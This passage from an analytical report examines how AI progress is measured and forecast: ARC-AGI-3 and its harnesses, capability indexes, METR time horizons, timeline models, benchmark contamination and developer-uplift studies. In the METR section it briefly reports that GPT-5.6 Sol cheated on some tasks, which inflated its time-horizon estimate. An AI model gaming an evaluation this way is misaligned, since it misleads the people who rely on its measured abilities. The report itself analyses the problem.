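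The best score at launch, 0.50%, is about what a system would get for efficiently completing the first level of four of the 55 test games and nothing else. Squaring efficiency also makes progress look sudden. If a system improves from 30% to 60% of human efficiency on every level, its score rises from 9% to 36%.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimated from game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder for both people and AI, so by that estimate Astra beat the average tester even with its lower score of 62.7%.

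ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the more favourable harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, and acknowledges that it was wrong. The comparison is incomplete by Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a player gains inside the game but not what the player learned before it. Astra also cost about $342 per game in its 99.9% run, compared with $13 to $18 for a human tester.

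### The dispute over the two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from different rules about what information is kept between actions. The standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it replaces the history with a summary when the history grows too long.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to the paper, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

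ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing more. It has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. When researchers built one around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the gain came from human insight into a particular kind of game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that a commercial harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to nearly 100%. A program can score 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves, so this claim matters only if the games were hidden.

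The provider adapter is different because it uses the same memory features as OpenAI's ordinary products, and these features contain no knowledge of the games. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that preserves reasoning is arguably closer to the conditions people played under. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9% score is more relevant to whether an AI system that people can use can learn these games. ARC Prize has changed its original policy and now publishes both scores, which works in AI's favour.

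TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score on the standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two models released a few months apart.

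Because the harness affects scores so much, it is harder to tell which ability models lacked when they scored low in early 2026. OpenAI blames memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. The foundation replies that models can read the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on that one game with the right harness. But that harness let the model process its game history with Python code, which could also have made up for poor perception. If memory or perception was the obstacle, the early scores understated how well models could already reason about unfamiliar situations, and Astra's rise overstates how much that reasoning improved.

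### How Chollet's view changed

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet launched a prize for solving ARC. He said that training language models on more data made them more skilled but not more intelligent, and he doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year (Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). He said he would change his mind if models repeatedly adapted to tasks that were new to them.

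o3 passed 80% six months later, and Chollet did change his mind about what such systems could do. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He did not conclude that scaling had worked, because he thought o3 searched through possible lines of reasoning in a way that earlier models did not. That was speculation about a system whose workings OpenAI had not published. The scores do fit it, since models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

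He also denied that o3 was AGI. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. A system that failed it had almost none of this ability, but passing showed only that a system had some, and was little evidence of how close it was to human intelligence.

Chollet has since predicted that AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, according to an automatic summary by Summify of an interview about ARC-AGI-3. This is a large change from 2024, when he did not think language models were on the path to AGI. But 2030 is the early end of a range, and his median may be later. The date also fits the foundation's release schedule, since the second and third versions came out in March 2025 and March 2026, and one version a year would put ARC-AGI-7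 in 2030. On this view, AI will have to get through several more tests before AGI arrives.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Critics accuse Chollet of playing down his own test once AI had passed it. They have some support from his 2019 paper, which suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence, and that its scope would be close to that of human thought. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a pass shows some fluid intelligence. A clip from the 2024 interview also circulated under the title *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*. TwinMind's automatic summary, which has the same title, lists a score of 80% as a possible sign of AGI, but it does not separate Patel's suggestions from Chollet's answers.

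Chollet had qualified these claims before anyone passed the test. In the 2019 paper he called them highly speculative and compared them to the failed hope that progress in chess would lead to broader intelligence. In the interview he said that if a model reached 80%, he would want to know how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation.

It's unclear whether o3 violated that condition. OpenAI trained it on three-quarters of the public training set, which is about 300 puzzles rather than millions, and the 2019 rules let test-takers use the whole set. OpenAI gave no further details of the training, and when o3 was announced, ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on ARC data. The training therefore justifies some caution about o3's score but is only a weak reason to dismiss it.

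In 2019, Chollet responded to a long-standing complaint that whenever a computer mastered something, critics decided it hadn't required intelligence. He argued that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. He designed ARC to be close to that exception. If a system can pass ARC-AGI-1 with only a little fluid intelligence, then his argument applies to his own benchmark, which measured much less than he had hoped.

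The charge is less convincing against the later versions. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3. The 2019 paper already lists the lack of interaction as a weakness and proposes scoring test-takers by how much feedback they need, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does. The foundation also says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated score would not prove AGI. Chollet did come to claim less about what passing the first test would mean, but there is little evidence that he made harder tests to avoid admitting that AI had passed it.

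### When nobody can write a harder test

In December 2024 Chollet proposed a standard for AGI that doesn't depend on any single benchmark. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives this same contrast as the design rule for every version of ARC.

Nobody can prove that it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The only evidence would be failed attempts, and the designers may just have run out of money or ideas. AI might never meet a literal reading of the standard, because people find some tasks easy for reasons unrelated to general intelligence. A system that did every desk job better than people could still fail a puzzle that depended on a quirk of human eyesight.

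A usable version would set the effort and the pass marks in advance. For example, AI might meet the standard if an experienced team with a year and a set budget could not produce a test that most people pass and the best models fail. To make ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried 414 candidate games on people and released 135, which gives an idea of the effort involved. But AI could meet this standard and still be unable to do most jobs. The foundation's testers had about 20 minutes per game, and a test that short can't show whether a system would learn a profession over several years.

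The standard implies only that designers will keep finding new tests until AI meets it, so it is little help in forecasting when that will happen. In March 2026 the foundation could still make games that people solved but on which the best models scored under 1%. Within six months, Astra had nearly solved them. Someone who judged the distance to AGI by the gap between people and AI on a new test would have found that gap near its maximum shortly before it nearly disappeared.

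The foundation may also move away from this standard, because it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Most people can't do frontier AI research, so a low score on a test of it would not reveal a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Such a test would give better evidence about an intelligence explosion than about whether AI has the ordinary abilities people share.

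### Why each version lasted less time

ARC-AGI-1 lasted 61 months from its publication to o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 11 months until the score of 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months until Astra's 99.9%. The ARC-AGI-3 figure depends on the choice of harness, passing score and start date. On the standard harness, Astra scored below the 85% that the foundation's grand prize required for the earlier versions. The foundation had also released three of the games in a preview in July 2025. Counting from the preview, ARC-AGI-3 lasted more than 13 months, longer than ARC-AGI-2.

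ARC-AGI-1 probably took five years and ARC-AGI-2 only one because the first required a new method; different start and end dates cannot explain the gap. Between 2020 and 2024, companies made their language models vastly larger, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to 5%. Scores rose quickly once models learned to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 used the same kind of puzzle, so companies could make progress by improving that method. Incentives also grew, with prize money rising from $20,000 in 2020 to $2 million in 2026.

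The shrinking time it took to solve each version of ARC-AGI is therefore good evidence that companies improve a successful method quickly, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 strengthens that evidence because it changed the format, and Astra still learned hidden games with no instructions. The trend is weaker evidence about how soon AI will acquire abilities that need another new method, because the series contains only one clear case where progress had to wait for a new method. ARC-AGI-4 could take years to solve, as the first version did, if it tests something that today's reasoning models cannot learn through more of the same training, even though extrapolating from 61, 11 and 6 months would predict a solution within a few months.

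## Combining many benchmarks and extrapolating to a date

Forecasters who extrapolate from how long each version of ARC-AGI lasted have only three data points. To get a longer trend, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, and OpenAI has one too.

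### One scale for old and new tests

Averaging a model's scores would not work, because different models take different tests. Few people run a 2020 model on a 2026 benchmark, and companies stop reporting results on tests that all their models pass. An index gets around this by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

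A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. Software then searches for the set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the known scores.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 120 and a new one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 120 scores 50% on the old test and never takes the new one. A model with an ability of 160 scores 73% on the new test and never takes the old one. A third model, with an ability of 140, takes both and scores 88% and 27%. Its two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, so the software can compare the first two models even though they have no test in common. A real index uses many models that took overlapping sets of tests.

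Solving a benchmark adds little to a model's score on such an index. A model with an ability of 160 should get 98% on the old test, and one with an ability of 180 should get 99.8%. An index can therefore keep distinguishing between stronger models only if people keep writing harder tests. Indexes built from different models or tests also have different scales. For example, Anthropic can include unreleased models in AECI, so AECI scores can't be read as ECI scores.

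### Whether growth is linear or exponential

Benchmark scores do not determine an index's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted benchmark score unchanged. Calling a model with an index score of 160 "14% more capable" than one with 140 is therefore meaningless.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends partly on the choice of scale. Someone could replace each ability with a number that doubles every ten points and rewrite the formula to match. The predictions would stay the same, but steady growth of 15 points a year would become exponential growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. On the original scale, with a slope of 0.1, every ten points multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. A straight line on ECI is therefore compatible with exponential growth in something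 else, such as the length of the tasks AI can do.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. This was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Rescaling an index smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp bend at a particular date. So if the change in 2024 was sudden, it is better evidence of faster progress than a gradual upward curve would be.

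Growth seems to have been fairly steady since then. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology outlet iXBT. The two figures cover different periods and may cover different models, so the gap is weak evidence of another acceleration. Epoch's data fit one speed-up followed by steady progress better than they fit progress that keeps accelerating. On AECI, however, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

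### Whether one number is enough

A single score for many benchmarks is informative only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in the benchmark scores of AI models released from 2019 to 2025.

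He had 39 models and 14 tests, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on the same five tests. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), contest mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

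Much of this could reflect newer models being better at everything. To check, Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how far each model fell above or below the line. The common factor still accounted for 77%. A model that scored above the trend on one of the five tests therefore usually did so on the others too, which supports combining them. It does not show that the same factor extends to abilities that none of the five tests measure, such as managing a long project.

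Krakauer also found that the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released over the next six months. He thinks companies had begun to specialise their models. But each figure comes from only seven models, and saturation could also cause such a drop. If every model scores between 92% and 96% on a test, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Noise on one test doesn't predict results on another, so the common factor would explain less of the variation even if the models were as general as before. Krakauer had complete scores for only four of the reasoning models that came next, too few to confirm a second factor.

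Another of his arguments for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After removing the common factor, he found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But all five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, which alone would make the average correlation about −0.25. Better evidence comes from the pairs of tests that were still positively correlated, contest mathematics with advanced science and arithmetic with programming, which suggest that two models with the same index score may have different strengths.

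### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which is easier to interpret than index points. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the five-step method.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170: 66 single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours.
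2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take.
3. It runs an AI agent on each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards 0% on the longest.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

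where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58, so the model should succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on them. It also applies only to tasks like METR's, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take a person five hours.

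In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled seven and a half times in about three years.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails on enough of the longer tasks. Once the model solves most of the longest ones, its 50% point lies beyond the data, and small changes in the results change the estimate a lot. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

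Human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR more often had to guess these times instead of measuring them.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the curve used to make the estimate. The choice matters most on the longest tasks, where there are few other results to constrain the curve. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings, so none of the three should be read as a precise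 measurement of ability.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Some forecasters instead estimate horizons from ECI. Using models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, they fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, then use it to estimate horizons for newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, more than 100 times Naam's estimates for real work inside OpenAI and Google. It also looks high by METR's trend, since an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May, doubling every four months, would have reached only about 6 hours by September. The line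 extends past the point where METR's measurements are reliable, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error in hours.

METR released a broader set of results on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for forecasts of an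 intelligence explosion.

### Objections to the time horizon

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are too tidy. Software can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR had rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how far they share the complications of real work. No model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

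METR replies that the trend was similar for tidier and messier tasks. If so, messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, which moves the forecast date later but does not overturn the forecast. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that none of the tasks scored above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The similar trends therefore don't show how fast AI is improving at research.

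Witkin also objects to METR's human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people in its own professional network, and it paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR offset this by paying bonuses for finishing quickly. If all the recorded times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, but the horizons are too long by that factor. If the true times are half the recorded ones, for example, every horizon is half as long, and AI reaches any given horizon one doubling time later.

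An error that grows with task length would distort the extrapolation more. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks it lists at 16 hours really take 8. When models' time horizon appears to have grown from 1 hour to 16, it has really doubled three times instead of four, so the true doubling time is a third longer than METR's estimate. METR timed few people on the longest tasks, so it can't easily rule this out.

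Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. By Witkin's count, about a third of the groups of related software tasks he could identify had public solutions. If newer models had learned more of these answers than older ones, the results would exaggerate the trend. This is a reason to put more weight on results from METR's newer tasks, if METR has kept them private.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, thinks unreliability is the main problem with current systems. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives his objection some support. Its horizon is almost five hours at 50% success, but extending the curve to 95% gives a horizon of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is very rough, because a few faulty tasks can have a large effect on a curve near 100%.

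How much this matters depends on the work. A researcher who can easily check a result may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that sends the output straight to customers won't. As Witkin acknowledges, METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons but have improved at a similar rate, so Marcus's objection doesn't show that reliability has stalled.

In an earlier essay, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also questioned measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Their objection is strongest when people apply METR's results outside software. Second Thoughts observed in 2025 that models able to do 50-minute programming tasks were still failing ARC-AGI-2. Human time does predict which of METR's tasks a model will fail, but a horizon measured on software doesn't apply to law or management.

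Marcus adds that exponential growth doesn't last, comparing forecasters to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. This is a good argument against extending the trend indefinitely, but it is less persuasive against extending it by a few doublings, because the horizon has doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

### From a horizon to a date

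To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and a target:

months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. Reaching 167 hours takes 5.75 doublings, because 167 ÷ 3.1 is about 54, or 2^5.75. The table shows the results for a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates, and one of seven months, close to the trend since 2019.

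| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.33 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The choice of target affects the forecast date about as much as the doubling time does. Raising the target from a work-month to a work-year delays the date by 14 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one delays the date by 17 months for the work-month target and 28 months for the work-year target.

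The dates also depend on the success rate required. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in the same month, requiring only 50% success makes each date nine or ten months earlier at the faster rate and almost 17 months earlier at the slower one. Lee, for example, extrapolates 50% horizons that double every six or seven months and expects AI to complete month-long tasks in 2028. At about the same rate, the 80% horizon in the table doesn't reach a month until September 2029.

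Even revising the tasks can move the forecast date by months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Over 5.75 doublings, that brings the date forward by almost four months. For comparison, if a new model's horizon is twice as long as the trend predicted and growth then continues at the old rate, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, which is four or seven months.

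All of these dates assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a horizon of one work-month in 18 months instead of 23 and one work-year in 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Such faster-than-exponential growth would make sense if an agent that can recover from its mistakes could keep working for as long as a task requires. But a slight upward bend in a few noisy data points is weak evidence for it, and the bend has a large effect on the forecast.

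The dates are also not forecasts of AGI, which requires much more than software skills. Second Thoughts argues that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work, just as the prices of wind turbines and transistors have fallen at different rates.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's model begins with a milestone called the Automated Coder. A leading AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model forecasts the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it. It then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require and predicts when companies will reach that level.

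The original version estimated this requirement by relating METR's past horizons to effective compute and extending that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model's creators, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, give two reasons for looking beyond horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree about how much the trend will bend upward as effective compute grows, and this can change the date a lot.

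They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. The target is easier to estimate, because they can ask how large the speed-up would be if AI did all the coding. In a simplified version of their method, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes the quantity zero when AI gives no help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity (uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

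This method doesn't require choosing a target horizon, but its inputs are uncertain too. Anthropic's employee surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. The group thinks employees probably overestimate the benefit. Part of the rise also came from Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Combined with Kokotajlo's other estimates, that doubling time would put the arrival of the Automated Coder around November 2027.

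The current uplift matters at least as much. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by a year, to about May 2029.

The full model can use horizons, uplift or AI company revenue to set the requirement. Revenue reflects work that customers find useful enough to pay for, whether or not anyone can turn it into a benchmark, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt new technology. Each of the three forecasters weights the methods, and the model combines them. It then simulates how automated coding and better AI judgment about research would speed up further progress. The August 2026 version also includes the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit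 from better software, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts, because all three methods rely on the same forecast of effective compute. If companies build data centres more slowly than forecast, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters' overall medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, even when they all assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

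## How far benchmark scores carry over to real work

Anyone who forecasts a date by extrapolating benchmark scores assumes that models will do about as well on real work as on the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, opens by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores "remains unclear". A model may lack the skill its score suggests, or it may have the skill but fail at real jobs because they also demand things the test leaves out.

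### How a score can rise without the ability

The simplest way for a benchmark score to overstate a model's skill is for the test's problems to end up in its training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems through skill and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It then scores 25% + 0.6 × 75% = 70%, and the extra ten points disappear when it gets new problems. If the next model has memorised half the answers, it scores 80% with no more skill than the first.

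A company can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test's without using the test's own problems. Greg Burnham suggests in an Epoch AI podcast that this could happen by accident, if a company buys training tasks that look a lot like a hidden benchmark. The model does learn something from this practice, but that doesn't mean it can also do work that looks different.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presents the Google model as built for "real-world coding". Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. But some Google employees doubted that the scores matched what the model could do and found its programming uneven, especially on websites and apps, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Others thought Google had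 caught up with its rivals. The impressions of a few employees are weak evidence, but they come from people who could use the model on their own work.

Faulty grading can distort scores too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the code, and automatic tests decide whether the edit works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests accept only one way of writing the fix, while others check for features that aren't in the description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

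OpenAI checked the problems where correct answers were most likely to have been rejected, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are still 16% of the full set. If the tests for those problems rejected every solution that didn't match the original fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score about 84%. To score much higher, a model would have to guess the missing details or remember them from training. A very high score on this benchmark is partly a sign of contamination, while a somewhat lower one may understate the model's ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as a case where scores levelled off because of faults in the test rather than limits in the models. The errors in the original FrontierMath problems could have held scores down in the same way.

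### Which benchmarks saturate fastest

Akhtar and colleagues also checked which design choices help a benchmark last. Besides age, the best predictor of saturation was size, and smaller tests were more likely to saturate. The trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

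Requiring open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to saturation. Multilingual tests saturated less often than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, saturated more often, but they were also older, so age may be the cause. The evidence that keeping questions private doesn't help is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

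The result for small tests follows partly from how Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation. Their index rises with statistical uncertainty, which is greater for small tests. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 81%, the index is 0.72 for a test with 100 questions, which counts as saturated, but 0.04 for a test with 10,000. A larger test can distinguish similar models for longer, but its size doesn't make the tasks harder to master.

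Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older tests saturate because companies keep optimizing their models for them. Their data can't show whether the models learned the skill itself or only the form of it that the tests measure. Researchers have to look at work outside the tests to find out.

### Why benchmarks favour tidy tasks

Most benchmarks use a computer program to mark the answers, because paying people to mark every new model's work is expensive. This limits designers to tasks for which they can define success precisely and in advance. Designers also tend to give the model all the necessary information at the start, since a task that depended on a colleague's reply would be hard to repeat identically for every model.

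MirrorCode, a programming benchmark developed by Epoch AI and METR, gives an AI model a program's documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. The model must write a new program that produces the same output, and it can compare the two any number of times. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, says that AI has done this for a program with about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses that an engineer without AI would need several weeks, though he calls the guess extremely speculative. Few software projects begin with so complete a description of the finished product, and finding out what the customer wants can take as much effort as writing the code.

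Human graders make it possible to test messier work, but the tasks can still be tidy. In GDPVal, a human-graded OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many desk jobs, models are given the necessary documents and have to produce a finished piece of work, usually a single file. Burnham described it as close to saturated. He contrasted it with the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects from the freelance site Upwork and has graders judge whether the customer would have accepted the AI's version. Models did very badly on these projects, and one that was asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob.

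The contrast shows that two benchmarks of paid work can give opposite impressions of how close AI is to doing people's jobs. It does not isolate the effect of messiness, because most of the freelance projects call for images, video or other media. Some of the failures probably came from poor visual skills, which may have improved in newer models.

Burnham thinks people expect too much from benchmarks. Unless a company has cheated, he argues, a model that does well on a set of science questions can answer similar ones, but nobody should have inferred that it could do a scientist's job. Adamczewski replies that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer such questions to affect the economy much more than it did. He also points out that nobody can say exactly which tasks are similar enough for a score to apply. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because the work they care about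 always differs from the test in some way. Forecasters who have repeatedly expected too much from high scores, as Adamczewski did, should expect less from the next one, even before they know what the test failed to measure.

### Experiments with working developers

From February to June 2025, METR tested whether AI helps with real work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

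At the time, OpenAI's o1 could already complete about half of METR's 40-minute benchmark tasks. A model could therefore do well on isolated programming tasks and still slow down people who knew their projects well. The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

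METR thinks the real benefit was larger, because some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, it saves 20 of the 100 hours. But if the developer holds back those two, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

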